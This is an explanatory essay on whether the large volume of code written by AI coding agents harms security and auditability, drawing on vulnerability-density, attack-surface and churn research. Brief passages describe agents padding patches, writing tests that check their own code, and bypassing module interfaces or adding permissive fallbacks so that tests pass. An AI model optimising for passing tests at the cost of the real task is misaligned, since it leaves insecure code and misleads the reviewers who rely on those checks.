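# Code volume from autonomous coding agents as a security and audit problem

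## What coding agents produce and why the amount matters

A coding agent is an AI system that reads a code repository (the files that make up a program), edits those files and runs tests, over many steps and with little human input. Examples include OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Devin. Agents write software faster than people can read it, and often write more than the task needs. Security engineers have long preferred small programs because every line can contain a flaw and somebody has to check it. If they are right, the volume of code that agents produce could make software less secure and harder to audit, even if each line is as good as a human programmer's.

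### How an agent handles a task

A coding agent consists of a language model, which can only take in and produce text, and a program that gives it tools. When the model outputs a request to search the repository, open a file, change some lines or run a command, the program carries out the request and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. The model then outputs another request, and so on until it stops.

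Suppose a web application crashes whenever a user uploads an empty file, and someone files a bug report. A coding agent given the report searches for the code that handles uploads and opens the likely files. It may run the program to reproduce the crash. It then edits the code and runs the project's tests. If a test fails, it reads the error messages and edits again. Once the tests pass, it submits its patch (the set of added and deleted lines) as a pull request, which the project's maintainers can merge, send back or reject. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) contrasts this way of working with that of earlier assistants, which suggested single lines to a programmer at the keyboard.

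The cycle can run for hours. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a routine upgrade that began to crash tens of thousands of jobs on the company's computers. An engineer gave Claude, Anthropic's model, a little text and access to the machines. Claude tried one setting at a time until it found the debugging option that caused the crashes, and confirmed a fix in about two hours.

Unless someone asks for brevity, no step in this cycle favours a short patch. The agent fixing the upload bug could add a single check for an empty file. It could also add a new validation module, a configuration option and a fallback for a situation that never arises, and the tests would still pass. The effort of typing discourages human programmers from writing some of this extra code, but agents don't have that constraint.

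### How much code AI now writes

The companies that build coding agents also use them heavily. Anthropic reports that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase, up from low single digits before Claude Code appeared in February 2025. Google said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of its new code, up from 50% the previous autumn. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) still gave that figure in late October, but noted that Google's engineers approve the code.

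On GitHub, where most of the world's programmers share their repositories, more than 40% of pull requests in September 2026 began with an agent's draft, up from 17% in March. EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) takes these numbers from GitHub's annual report, *Octoverse* (2026), and puts the September count of such pull requests at 110 million, about six times the March count. The count grew much faster than the share, so the total number of pull requests must have more than doubled in those six months. Agents' pull requests added to the human ones instead of replacing them.

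These percentages are less certain than they look because they depend on which code is counted. After Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that AI wrote 90% of the code on many of the company's teams, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* put the company-wide average for merged lines nearer 50%. Anthropic now says that its leaders' estimates of 90% or more include scripts and experimental code, while the 80% figure covers only lines merged to production. The remaining 20% also includes some lines generated by tools rather than typed by people. Nobody has measured the share for the industry as a whole. The closest figure EconoTimes gave comes from a survey by Sonar, a company that sells code-checking tools, in which respondents guessed that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of the code they contributed in 2025.

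The AI share of code also doesn't show whether there is more code than before. If an agent typed the same lines an engineer would have typed, the AI share would be 100% but the amount of code would not change. The most useful company figure on the amount also comes from Anthropic. The number of lines its typical engineer merged per day was eight times as high in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, after staying flat for four years. Anthropic says this rise almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In a March poll of 130 of its research staff, the median respondent estimated producing four times as much with AI as without it, and the company suspects that this is also somewhat high.

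The gap between eight and four can't simply be read as padding, because the two figures use different baselines (2024 in one case, no AI at all in the other). Some of the extra lines also went into work that people had put off for years. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes to reduce one class of errors, a job that the supervising engineer thought would have taken a human four years.

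### Necessary code, surplus code and what a line count includes

Code volume is the amount of code in a system or a change, usually counted in lines. Some of it is necessary, since a company that wants ten new features needs code to implement them. Surplus code is code that someone could remove without changing the behaviour the task requires. The distinction matters for policy as well as measurement, because cutting more than the surplus means building less.

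The size of a patch is therefore weak evidence that it contains surplus code. Kraishan compared 37,623 pull requests from public repositories, opened between December 2024 and July 2025. The median human pull request changed 52 lines. The medians for Devin, Codex, Copilot and Cursor ranged from 61 to 96, and Claude Code's was 495. But people choose which agent gets which job, and larger jobs need larger patches. The sample also contains only 459 pull requests from Claude Code, all from versions that Anthropic has since replaced several times.

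A better test compares an agent's patch with a developer's patch for the same real bug. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, did this with SWE-bench Verified, a standard collection of real bug reports from open-source projects. They found that agents' patches were consistently longer than the developers' patches, even for agents that solved most of the tasks.

Even here, calling code "surplus" is a judgement, because bug reports rarely specify everything the repaired program should do. If the agent fixing the upload bug also adds a limit on file size, those lines will count as excess on a benchmark, since the tests pass without them, but a security engineer may want them.

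The purpose of the lines matters too. Product code runs for users, and attackers normally look there for a way in. Tests run on developers' machines and are seldom useful to an attacker, but somebody still has to read them. Wang and colleagues point out that when an agent writes both the code and its tests, the tests are no longer independent evidence that the code is right, so a person must check whether they capture what the user wanted. Comments, the notes that programmers leave for one another, have no effect when the program runs, but they still add to the line count, and some pull requests contain more of them than others. In Kraishan's sample, the median pull request from Claude Code was nearly 8% comment lines, while the median human one had none.

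Generated files are a further complication. A tool produces them from a shorter source, and a single file can add thousands of lines that nobody expects to read. To deal with them, Kraishan excludes any change with more than 5,000 added lines from the code analysis. This rule is sensible, but it could also exclude very large patches that an agent wrote, which are of most interest here.

Churn is a related measure: how much or how often code is added, changed or deleted over a period. A program can keep the same volume for a year while its developers rewrite the same thousand lines every week. Definitions vary, and some of them flatter large patches. Kraishan counts the commits (saved sets of changes) that touch a pull request's most-changed file in the 90 days after merging, and divides by the size of the pull request:

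churn = 100 × later commits ÷ lines changed

A 40-line pull request that needs four later commits scores 10, while a 400-line pull request that also needs four scores 1. If the longer one does the same job with 360 lines of padding, the padding makes it look ten times easier to maintain.

High churn is one possible sign of technical debt, the extra work that a shortcut or clumsy design adds to every later change. A duplicated function is a typical example. It works at first, but if someone later fixes a flaw in one copy without knowing about the other, the flaw remains in the second copy.

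### The vocabulary of software security

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone break a system's security rules, for instance by reading another customer's files. Most bugs are not vulnerabilities. The upload crash is a vulnerability if any stranger can use it to take down the whole site, but not if it only disrupts one user's session.

A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) entry records one vulnerability in one product. CVE-2021-44228, for example, is the flaw found in 2021 in Log4j, a widely used Java component. A CWE (Common Weakness Enumeration) entry describes a class of mistake that can occur in any program. CWE-798 covers passwords and keys written directly into the code, and CWE-89 covers database commands that an outsider's input can alter. CVE counts depend on somebody finding a flaw and reporting it, so a program with no entries may be secure, or nobody may have examined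 it carefully.

Static analysis, which automatically inspects code for suspect patterns without running it, is an easier way to count vulnerabilities, but a match only hints at one. For that reason, Kraishan, who searched for patterns from eight CWE classes, calls the matches "smells". Kraishan also reports that an early version of one pattern matched ordinary references between files, which inflated the count for its class roughly 150-fold. Studies that report "vulnerabilities" found only by a scanner may contain similar errors.

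Vulnerability density is the number of vulnerabilities per thousand lines of code. It allows a fair comparison between programs of different sizes, but it can mislead when the question is how size itself affects security. If a system has 200,000 lines with 100 vulnerabilities, and an agent adds 100,000 lines with 20 more, the density falls from 0.5 to 0.4. An attacker nevertheless has 120 vulnerabilities to choose from instead of 100. Density is therefore useful for judging whether agents write worse code than people, but the total number of vulnerabilities matters more for judging whether the added code makes systems less secure.

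Some flaws are also easier to reach than others. A system's attack surface consists of the entry points, data channels and privileges through which an attacker can reach it, and researchers have developed formal ways to measure it. Line count is a poor guide to the size of the attack surface, because two thousand lines of internal arithmetic may not enlarge it, while five lines that accept requests from the open internet add an entry point.

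An audit is a systematic examination of code to establish what it does and whether it is secure. It requires more work than ordinary code review, in which a colleague reads a pull request before it is merged, mainly to check whether the change does its job. An auditor has to trace how outside data moves through the system and what it can affect along the way. Even harmless surplus code takes up the auditor's time, because the auditor has to examine it to learn that it is harmless.

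### Three separate claims

The worry about agents and code volume combines three claims:

1. Agents write more code than their tasks need.
2. More code brings more vulnerabilities and more exposed interfaces.
3. More code leaves a smaller share of it properly audited.

Each of these claims can be true without the others. An agent may pad its patches with redundant checks and long-winded tests, which are surplus but give an attacker no new way in. Another agent may write only what its users ask for, but if they ask for ten times as many features, and each feature brings the usual number of flaws and a new way into the system, the software becomes less secure. Instructing that agent to write concisely would not help, because none of its code is surplus.

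More code makes auditing harder even if none of it is unnecessary or flawed. Suppose a team can carefully read 10,000 lines a week and its weekly output rises from 10,000 lines to 80,000, the same eightfold rise that Anthropic reports. The share the team reads falls from all of it to an eighth. All 80,000 lines may be necessary and correct, but nobody has read enough of them to know. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found that review times rose when companies adopted agents, evidence of the pressure on reviewers.

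The audited share need not fall, however, if reading speeds up along with writing. At Anthropic, an automated reviewer, a version of Claude, now reads every proposed change before it can merge. The company ran the reviewer over its past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on its claude.ai service. The audited share of Anthropic's code is therefore 100% if automated review counts, but it may be dropping every quarter if a person has to understand what the code does. Much of the disagreement over the third claim arises because writers define "audited" differently.

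## Theoretical reasons to expect larger code to be less secure

The preference for small programs began as an argument about auditing. In the early 1970s, the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. It worried mainly that a user with a legitimate account would write a program to seize control of the machine. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), the report of an expert panel, recommended building systems around a reference monitor, which checks each attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the program's user may do.

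Anderson set three conditions for the mechanism that checks access. It must be tamper-proof, every access must go through it, and it must be "small enough to be subject to analysis and tests" that are demonstrably complete. The mechanism must be small because everything else relies on it, so somebody has to establish that it works in every case. If it is too large for that, nobody has grounds to certify the system, even if the code contains no flaws.

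Trying to break into a system is no substitute for this analysis, because a failed attack shows only that one team did not find a way in. Anderson noted that every known "tiger team", a group that attacks a system to test it, had succeeded.

GCOS III, the operating system of a Honeywell mainframe, failed Anderson's test. The hardware confined each user's program to its own part of memory, but this check was off while most of GCOS ran, so not every access was checked. Even if GCOS itself is counted as the checking mechanism, it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many for a complete analysis.

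Three years later, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* turned the idea into a general design principle, economy of mechanism: "Keep the design as simple and small as possible." Four decades later, Levchenko (2017), in *Principles*, was still using the original page to teach computer security. Saltzer and Schroeder argued that ordinary use doesn't reveal security flaws. For example, users who can read other customers' files won't notice the flaw if they never try to. Finding such flaws therefore requires inspecting the software line by line, which is practical only if there isn't much of it.

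The argument is strongest for the code that enforces security, which may be a small part of the whole.

### The trusted computing base

The trusted computing base (TCB) is the hardware and software on which a system's security depends. Lampson, Abadi and colleagues (1992), in *Authentication in Distributed Systems*, distinguish it from the much larger rest of the system, which can misbehave without affecting security. For example, a server deciding whether someone may open a file may need a lot of code to search databases and contact distant machines for evidence of that person's rights. But if a simple algorithm checks the evidence at the end, only that algorithm and the encryption it relies on need to be in the TCB. A flaw in the search code might then cause the server to refuse a legitimate request, but not to grant a forged one.

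In a system built like this, a thousand surplus lines in the search code would do little harm, but fifty in the checking algorithm would all need careful reading. Most software has no such boundary. In a typical web application, the login code, the payment code and a function that formats dates all run in one process, with the same access to memory and the same database password. An attacker who takes control of the date function controls everything else too, so the function is part of the TCB. Nearly every line an agent adds to such an application therefore enlarges the TCB.

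### Density times size

A separate argument concerns the number of flaws. If vulnerabilities occur at a steady rate per line, then:

expected vulnerabilities = density × size

Suppose a program has *s* lines and a density of *d*. Someone writes another version that does the same job in *k* times as many lines, with a density of *d′*. The longer version has fewer expected vulnerabilities only if:

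*d′* × *k* × *s* < *d* × *s*, which simplifies to *d′* < *d* ÷ *k*

Code that is twice as long must therefore have less than half the density to come out ahead.

Code can have fewer vulnerabilities per line and still have more in total. Suppose, hypothetically, that a programmer writes 1,000 lines with one vulnerability per 2,000 lines, so the expected number is 0.5. An agent does the same job in 2,500 lines, with one vulnerability per 4,000 lines. The agent's code has half as many vulnerabilities per line, but its expected number is 0.625, a quarter more than the programmer's. To match the programmer's expected number, the agent would have to get down to one per 5,000 lines. Attackers often need only one flaw, so the chance of having at least one also matters. If flaws occur independently, that chance is about 39% for the programmer's code and 46% for the agent's.

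The rule compares two complete versions of a program. Code that an agent adds to an existing program can only raise the total number of flaws, as in the earlier 200,000-line example, unless it prevents or blocks flaws elsewhere.

The model also depends on what the line count includes. If an agent spreads one long expression over ten lines, the size rises tenfold and the density falls to a tenth, but the program is no more or less secure. Conversely, an agent could cut a 300-line patch to two lines by importing a package that does the job, but the program would then contain the whole package, which might be 50,000 lines long. Many products came to include Log4j through imports like this. A reward for short patches should also count imported code.

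A more serious weakness is that the model treats all flaws as equally useful to an attacker. A flaw on the login page counts the same as one in code that no outsider can reach.

### Measuring exposure instead of size

Manadhata and Wing (2011), in *A Formal Model for a System's Attack Surface*, measured a system's exposure to attack rather than its number of flaws. They argued that vendors will always ship software with some undiscovered flaws, so they should limit what an attacker can do with those flaws as well as improve their code.

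To attack a system, someone usually has to send data into it or get data out. Manadhata and Wing list three kinds of resource that an attacker can use for this:

- methods, the functions in the program's code
- channels, such as network connections
- data items, such as files and cookies, that both the program and outsiders can read or write

A resource is part of the attack surface only if an attacker can use it in an attack. Its contribution depends on how much damage it allows and how much effort an attacker needs to use it:

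contribution = damage potential ÷ effort

Manadhata and Wing add up the contributions of methods, channels and data separately, which gives three totals. A method that runs with an administrator's privileges adds more to its total than one that runs with an ordinary user's. They use the totals only to compare similar systems, such as two versions of the same program.

One patch to a web application might add 500 lines of helper functions that nothing in the application calls. Another might add 20 lines that open an endpoint (an address on the server that answers requests) and return customer records without requiring a login. At one flaw per 2,000 lines, the density model gives 0.25 expected vulnerabilities for the helpers and 0.01 for the endpoint, so the helpers look 25 times as dangerous.

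The attack surface measure reverses the order, ranking the endpoint above the helpers. The helpers contribute nothing because no outside data reaches them. The endpoint is a new method that anyone on the internet can use. With invented scores of 8 for damage potential and 1 for effort, it adds 8 to the total for methods. Requiring a login might raise the effort to 4 and reduce the contribution to 2. The total for channels stays the same because the server was already accepting web requests.

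This is the better ranking. The 20 lines may do exactly what the agent intended and still expose the customer database. But the helpers may not stay unreachable. An agent working on a later feature could find an unused helper in the repository and connect it, and any flaw it contains, to a live page.

The size of a system's attack surface doesn't measure how many vulnerabilities the system has. Manadhata and Wing stress that a system with a large attack surface may have few vulnerabilities. A more recent proposal, *Attack Surface Score for Software Systems*, is meant to account for both. It combines the ratio of damage to effort with CVE and CWE data to give each application a score between 0 and 1.

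Another difficulty is that data continues past the entry point. An uploaded photo may pass through a dozen functions before it reaches the one with the flaw. Theisen, Krishna and Williams, in *Strengthening the Evidence that Attack Surfaces Can Be Approximated with Stack Traces*, criticise Manadhata's approach for missing this flow. They used Firefox crash reports instead, reasoning that a crash caused by outside activity shows where outside data can go. The files named in those reports made up 8.4% of the total but contained 72.1% of the known vulnerabilities.

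That is good evidence that the location of code matters, though the contrast may be somewhat exaggerated, because files that crash often may be longer and engineers are more likely to examine them and find their flaws. The pattern is also weaker in Windows. Williams's *Detecting the 1%* presents figures showing that 48.4% of Windows's compiled files contained 94.8% of its vulnerabilities.

### Interactions between components

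Some vulnerabilities exist only because of how two pieces of code interact, even though each works correctly on its own. Suppose one function checks that the name of an uploaded file doesn't point outside the upload folder, and an agent later adds another function that decodes special characters in file names. If the decoder runs after the check, an attacker can get a forbidden path past the check by encoding it.

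The number of pairs of components that could produce a flaw together grows faster than the program. A program with *n* components has *n*(*n* − 1) ÷ 2 possible pairs, so 10 components have 45 pairs and 20 have 190. If each pair had the same small chance of producing a flaw, doubling the number of components would roughly quadruple the expected number of such flaws. This is one way to understand security expert Bruce Schneier's remark, quoted by Williams, that "complexity is the worst enemy of security."

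In real programs most pairs never interact, so the number of pairs is only an upper limit on the number of interactions. Good design keeps the actual number well below that limit. If the 20 components form four modules of five, and modules communicate only through one fixed interface each, there are 10 pairs inside each module and 6 pairs of modules. An auditor then has 46 combinations to consider instead of 190. This reduction depends on all communication between modules going through those interfaces. If an agent writes code that accesses another module's data directly because that is the quickest way to pass a test, the auditor has to consider some of the excluded pairs again.

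Isolation limits the harm when something goes wrong. If the code that resizes photos runs in a separate process with no access to the customer database, an attacker who controls that process gets only photos. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended giving every program the fewest privileges it needs, partly to limit this kind of damage and partly to leave fewer programs to audit when someone suspects misuse. An extra thousand lines of code inside the isolated process would add much less risk than the same lines in the main application.

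The choice of programming language also matters. In C, a program can write past the end of the memory reserved for a piece of data and overwrite whatever comes next, which attackers have long used to take control of machines. Memory-safe languages such as Java and Rust prevent nearly all such errors, however long the program is, except where the programmer turns the protection off. They don't prevent logic errors. The unprotected endpoint would be just as dangerous in Rust, and the Log4j flaw was in Java code.

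### Extra code that makes a system safer

Some code exists only to stop attacks, and omitting it would make a program shorter but less secure. The most familiar example is input validation, which rejects data that is too long, malformed or otherwise suspect. Suppose an agent adds 50 lines of validation to the hypothetical 1,000-line program with 0.5 expected vulnerabilities. At the same density, the new lines add 0.025 expected vulnerabilities. They still make the program more secure overall if they block more than 5% of the existing ones, which competent validation should easily do.

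Saltzer and Schroeder's list of design principles begins with economy of mechanism, but it also includes complete mediation, which usually takes more code to follow. Complete mediation requires a system to check every access to every object. Saltzer and Schroeder even distrusted programs that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because the user may have lost the permission since then.

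The two principles are compatible if the checks are in one place, so the objection justifies only a single check. Suppose an agent instead writes a separate ten-line permission check for each of 20 pages. An auditor then has 200 lines to read, any of the 20 checks could contain a mistake, and the next page someone adds may have no check at all. A single check that every request must pass through, which is essentially Anderson's reference monitor, needs about ten lines.

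Code that looks defensive can make a system less secure. For example, an agent may write a fallback that lets users continue when the service that stores their permissions is down. The application stays up and the tests pass, but during an outage anyone can open anything. The safe response is to refuse access until the service returns. Saltzer and Schroeder pointed out that people quickly notice a mistake that wrongly refuses access, while one that wrongly allows it can go unnoticed. An auditor has to read each fallback to find out whether it refuses or allows access, so the audit takes longer when an agent writes many of them.

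### Unknown densities and unknown reachability

Applying the break-even rule to coding agents requires knowing how much longer their code is than human code and how the vulnerability densities compare. The SWE-bench comparison suggests that *k* is above 1 for bug fixes, but the densities can't be derived from theory. If agents wrote twice as many lines as people, their code would contain twice as many vulnerabilities at equal density, but only two-thirds as many at a third of the density.

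Theory also doesn't predict what kind of code the surplus will be. It could be mostly unused helpers and tests, fallbacks and endpoints that run on a public server, or validation that stops real attacks. If a patch has 300 surplus lines, someone has to examine them to tell which kind they are.

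## Studies of size, churn and vulnerabilities in human-written software

Researchers have used programmers' records of what they changed, when they changed it and which changes later needed a security fix to test whether larger and more heavily changed code is more often vulnerable. Their results show how code volume and vulnerabilities have been related, and how hard it is to separate the effect of size from the effects of other factors that vary with it. The results can't give the density of flaws in agents' code, because people wrote the programs studied.

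### Vulnerable files in Firefox and the Linux kernel

Shin, Meneely and colleagues (2011), in *Evaluating Complexity, Code Churn, and Developer Activity Metrics as Indicators of Software Vulnerabilities*, examined the Firefox web browser and the kernel (the core) of Red Hat Enterprise Linux 4, each with more than two million lines of code. They called a file vulnerable if developers had fixed a vulnerability in it after release, and neutral if nobody had found one. Vulnerable files were rare. In the kernel, 194 of 13,568 files were vulnerable.

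They then took 28 measurements of each file. Fourteen measured complexity, including the number of lines, functions and branches. Three measured churn: how often developers had changed the file, how many lines they had changed and how many they had added since creating it. The other eleven described the developers, including how many had worked on the file and how much they worked with the rest of the team.

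In both programs, 24 of the 28 measurements separated vulnerable files from neutral ones in the expected direction. Vulnerable files tended to be longer, to have more branches, and to have been changed more often and by more people. The proportion of comments was one of the four measurements that failed to do so in at least one program.

A difference in averages doesn't tell an auditor which files to open, so Shin and colleagues also trained statistical models to pick out the vulnerable ones. For Firefox, they trained on earlier releases and tested on the next. For the kernel, where they had only one release, they repeatedly trained on nine-tenths of the files and tested on the rest. The kernel results were:

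| Measurements used | Vulnerable files found | Share of all files flagged | Share of all lines flagged | Known vulnerabilities in flagged files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complexity | 90% | 44% | 85% | 92% |
| Churn | 82% | 25% | 58% | 85% |
| Developer activity | 81% | 24% | 58% | 84% |
| All three | 84% | 25% | 62% | 87% |

The combined model wrongly flagged 24% of the neutral files. In the Firefox release that the paper describes in most detail, it found 85% of the vulnerable files and again wrongly flagged 24% of the neutral ones.

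An auditor choosing files at random would have to open about 84% of all files to find 84% of the vulnerable ones. With the combined model, the auditor would open only 25%, or about 71% fewer files. But the flagged files hold 62% of the code along with 87% of the vulnerabilities, so the auditor would read only about 28% fewer lines than with a random choice.

The gap exists because the flagged files are long. Shin and colleagues' kernel figures work out to about 3,400 files flagged by the model, with 1.9 million lines in total, or roughly 560 lines each. The other 10,200 files average about 115 lines. Flagged files are therefore nearly five times as long as the rest on average, and the ratio for Firefox is almost identical.

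The flagged kernel files had about four times as many known vulnerabilities per line as the rest. They held 87% of the vulnerabilities in 62% of the lines, while the other files held 13% in 38%. Length alone therefore doesn't explain the whole result, though it could explain part of it. Even if flaws occurred at a steady rate per line, a file five times as long would be about five times as likely to contain one, so a model could do well just by flagging long files.

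For the model that used only complexity, the same calculation gives a ratio of about two. That model reduced the lines an auditor had to read by just 7% in the kernel, and for one Firefox release it required slightly more reading than a random choice. Complexity measurements mostly reflect length. *VCCFinder* (Perl, Dechand and colleagues, 2015) cites earlier work by Graylin and colleagues in which the number of branching paths rose almost in proportion to the number of lines. A file's history of changes seems to provide information beyond its length.

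Even for the better models, no more than about 5% of the flagged files had a known vulnerability. The combined model flagged 2,640 files in one Firefox release, and Shin and colleagues calculated that one engineer inspecting a file a day would need more than seven years to finish.

### The commits that introduced vulnerabilities

A file can grow long and change many times over a decade, so file-level studies can't show whether its vulnerabilities came from one large change or a hundred small ones. In commit-level studies, researchers look for the change that introduced each vulnerability and call it a vulnerability-contributing commit.

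Researchers usually find the commit that introduced a vulnerability by working backwards from the fix. The version control system Git can show which commit last changed any line. If the fix deletes a faulty line, the commit that last changed that line may have introduced the vulnerability. If the fix adds a missing check, the candidates are the commits that last changed the lines just before and after it. Perl and colleagues chose the commit that came up most often.

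In *When a Patch Goes Bad* (2013), Meneely, Srinivasan and colleagues manually traced 68 vulnerabilities in the widely used Apache HTTP Server to 124 commits, spread over 17 years, that contributed to them. On average, these commits had more than twice the churn of other commits, even after adjusting for lines of code.

Perl and colleagues automated the process for 66 projects in C and C++, with 170,860 commits in all. They traced 718 vulnerabilities to 640 commits, since one commit can introduce several flaws. The averages per commit were:

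| | Contributing commits | Other commits |
|---|---|---|
| Lines added | 306 | 72 |
| Lines deleted | 74 | 37 |
| Functions added | 6.5 | 1.0 |
| Functions modified | 6.8 | 3.6 |

A few enormous commits can distort an average but not the paper's rank statistics, which imply that a randomly chosen contributing commit adds more lines than a randomly chosen other commit about 81% of the time. For deletions the figure is only about 60%. Perl and colleagues conclude that vulnerabilities tend to enter with new code rather than through edits to existing code. They overstate the contrast by calling the difference in deletions insignificant, since the p-value they report passes their own threshold, but that difference is certainly weaker than the one in additions.

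One of their examples comes from FFmpeg, a program for processing video. A contributor with little previous work on the project added a large block of code for reading a video format from old LucasArts games. The code miscalculated sizes when an image had unusual dimensions, so a crafted file could make the program access memory outside an array.

These figures don't show that large commits are worse line for line. Suppose a project has 90 commits of 10 lines and 10 commits of 600 lines, and every line is equally likely to contain a flaw. The average commit has 69 lines. But the ten large commits contain 6,000 of the 6,900 lines, so they introduce 87% of the flaws, and the average flaw arrives in a commit of about 520 lines. Contributing commits therefore look more than seven times as large as the average commit.

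The fourfold difference in lines added is therefore what one would expect if more code simply brought more flaws. This supports the worry about volume, but gives no reason to think that splitting a 600-line change into ten smaller ones would help, unless people read the smaller ones more carefully.

Tracing errors may also exaggerate the difference. Perl and colleagues checked 96 of their contributing commits by hand and found three mistakes, all involving very large commits. In one case, a developer had fixed a flaw in the image library libtiff and upgraded a build tool in the same commit, so most of the lines had nothing to do with the flaw. Even at a 3% error rate, a few wrongly blamed upgrades of several thousand lines each would raise the average a lot. *Back to the Roots* (2026) tested 12 tracing techniques on Java projects, because nobody had systematically measured their accuracy.

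Perl and colleagues wanted to help auditors choose what to read, which doesn't require knowing why a signal works. They trained a classifier on commits up to the end of 2010, using the code, its size and its author's history, and tested it on commits from 2011 to 2014. It flagged 89 of nearly 80,000 commits, 53 of which had introduced a known vulnerability. Flawfinder, a static analysis tool, had to flag 5,513 commits to find the same number. Both missed about three-quarters of the commits that had introduced known vulnerabilities.

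### Why people write large commits

Large commits and the flaws in them may have a common cause, and inexperience is a likely candidate. Meneely and colleagues found that a commit was twice as likely to introduce a vulnerability when its author was new to the code. In the projects that Perl and colleagues studied, developers whose commits contributed to vulnerabilities had written an average of 5% of their project's commits, against 15% for those who wrote other commits. A newcomer who contributes a whole feature at once will produce a large commit, and may introduce a flaw because the surrounding code is unfamiliar.

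Haste may also confound the link between the size of a change and its vulnerabilities. *When Are OSS Developers More Likely to Introduce Vulnerable Code Changes?* identified 60 changes that introduced vulnerabilities into Android, Google's phone operating system. Developers were more likely to write them shortly before a release than just after one. If developers also merge their largest changes before a deadline, size will appear to add more risk than it does.

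These explanations limit how far the results apply to coding agents. When a person submits 600 lines, the change may be large because the person is new, facing a deadline or building an ambitious feature. An agent can write 600 lines where 60 would do, with no deadline and little extra effort. The part of the association that exists because any line can contain a mistake should carry over to agents, but the part that comes from human circumstances may not.

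### Churn relative to size

Large components have more lines to change, so a count of changed lines partly reflects component size. Relative churn corrects for this by dividing the amount of change by the size of the component. Rewriting 400 lines gives a relative churn of 80% in a 500-line component and 0.8% in a 50,000-line component.

Nagappan and Ball (2005) applied relative measures of code churn to Windows Server 2003 in *Use of Relative Code Churn Measures to Predict System Defect Density*. Shin and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.93 between the failures that Nagappan and Ball's best model predicted and those that occurred after release, where 1 would be a perfect match in order. This correlation is very strong, and because the measures are relative, it can't come merely from large components having more changed lines. But it covers failures of all kinds, most of which an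 attacker couldn't use.

Churn today may partly measure how often scripts ran, whereas researchers who counted changes in 2005 or 2011 were mostly measuring how much people had reworked the code. *Source Code Hotspots* (Muzammil, Rehman and colleagues, 2026) examined the full histories of 91 active GitHub repositories to find the lines that change far more often than the rest. Automated accounts made 74% of the edits to those lines. The most common pattern, at 26%, was a routine update to a component's version number, and another 9% were formatting changes that went back and forth.

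Newer work has tended to extend the older measures to different questions rather than repeat the original studies. For example, *Process-based Indicators of Vulnerability Re-Introducing* (2025) applies measures of development activity to 76 commits that reintroduced vulnerabilities.

### Size as a confounder

A confounder is a third factor that produces an association between two others. For example, towns with more churches have more crime because large towns have more of both. By the late 1990s, many studies had found that certain design features of code predicted faults. In *The Confounding Effect of Class Size on the Validity of Object-oriented Metrics*, El Emam, Benlarbi and Goel (1999) suspected that class size was a confounder, because larger classes might have both more of these features and more faults.

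These features described classes, the units into which many programming languages divide a program. One was coupling, the extent to which a class depends on others. The theory was that heavily coupled classes are harder to understand, so programmers make more mistakes in them. But longer classes usually have more dependencies and more faults anyway.

El Emam and colleagues tested this on a large C++ telecommunications system, counting a class as faulty if it had caused a failure in use. When they looked at each feature alone, they found, as earlier studies had, that the features expected to predict faults did so. When they controlled for size, in effect comparing classes of similar length, none of the features predicted faults any more. They published a journal version in 2001. Tahir and Xiao (2021) report that a 2014 study by Zhou and colleagues also found that size had a significant confounding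 effect for most such features.

This result is good evidence about code volume, because size was the factor that remained. El Emam and colleagues doubted that many earlier studies had shown more than an association between size and faults.

Evanco (2003), in *Comments on "The Confounding Effect of Class Size"*, objected that class size is not a confounder. A confounder has to come causally before the factor it distorts, but a programmer adds length and connections to a class at the same time. If poor design makes a class longer and the extra length causes faults, controlling for size removes part of the design's real effect.

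I think Evanco is right about the logic, and it matters for agents.

An agent that copies a 40-line function instead of calling it makes the program both longer and worse designed. A study that controlled for length would therefore understate the harm of copying, while one that did not measure design would attribute all of that harm to length.

Faults and vulnerabilities also differ enough that evidence about one applies only loosely to the other. *Do Bugs Foreshadow Vulnerabilities?* (Camilo, Meneely and Nagappan, 2015) compared 374,686 bugs with 703 vulnerabilities in Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser. The files with the most bugs per line were not the files with the most vulnerabilities per line. The number of lines and the number of features were more closely associated with later vulnerabilities than any category of ordinary bug was.

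The link between complexity and vulnerabilities also varies between programs. Shin and colleagues describe a study of 14 web applications by Walden and colleagues, in which the correlations differed too much between applications to support a general rule.

### A kernel that grew faster than its faults

The Linux kernel grew enormously without a matching rise in faults. In *Faults in Linux 2.6*, Palix, Thomas and colleagues (2014) ran the same static analysis on every version from 2.6.0 (late 2003) to 3.0 (July 2011). They looked for a dozen kinds of mistake, such as using freed memory or failing to release a lock, and checked the matches by hand to remove false alarms.

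Over those years the code grew by 160%, but the number of faults rose by only 12.5%, from 751 in version 2.6.0 to about 845 in version 3.0. The number of faults per line fell by 57%. If it had stayed constant, version 3.0 would have had about 1,950 faults.

Fault density had roughly doubled during the kernel's earlier growth. Between version 1.0 and version 2.4.1, the kernel became more than 17 times as large and the number of faults rose more than 33-fold. Growth thus brought more faults than the simple model predicts in this earlier period and far fewer in the later one.

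Developers in the later period introduced faults at a growing rate, but in many versions they removed more than they added. In the hardware driver code, which made up over half the kernel, the number of contributors also rose, roughly in line with the number of lines, and the fault rate fell to the kernel's average. In the code for file systems and different processor types, fault rates were higher, and the number of authors grew more slowly than the number of people approving their patches.

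That history is encouraging about growth in general but less so about growth through agents, because Linux gained contributors along with code. A team that uses agents to write eight times as much code gets no extra people to find the faults, so it depends on automated tools to find a larger share of them.

Palix and colleagues also found that kernel versions with more churn tended to gain more new faults, but the number of new faults per change varied. Developers made an average of 138 changes a day in the first ten versions after 2.6.0, which had the highest rate of new faults per change in the whole period. The average rose to 168 changes a day in the next ten versions, yet these had the lowest rate.

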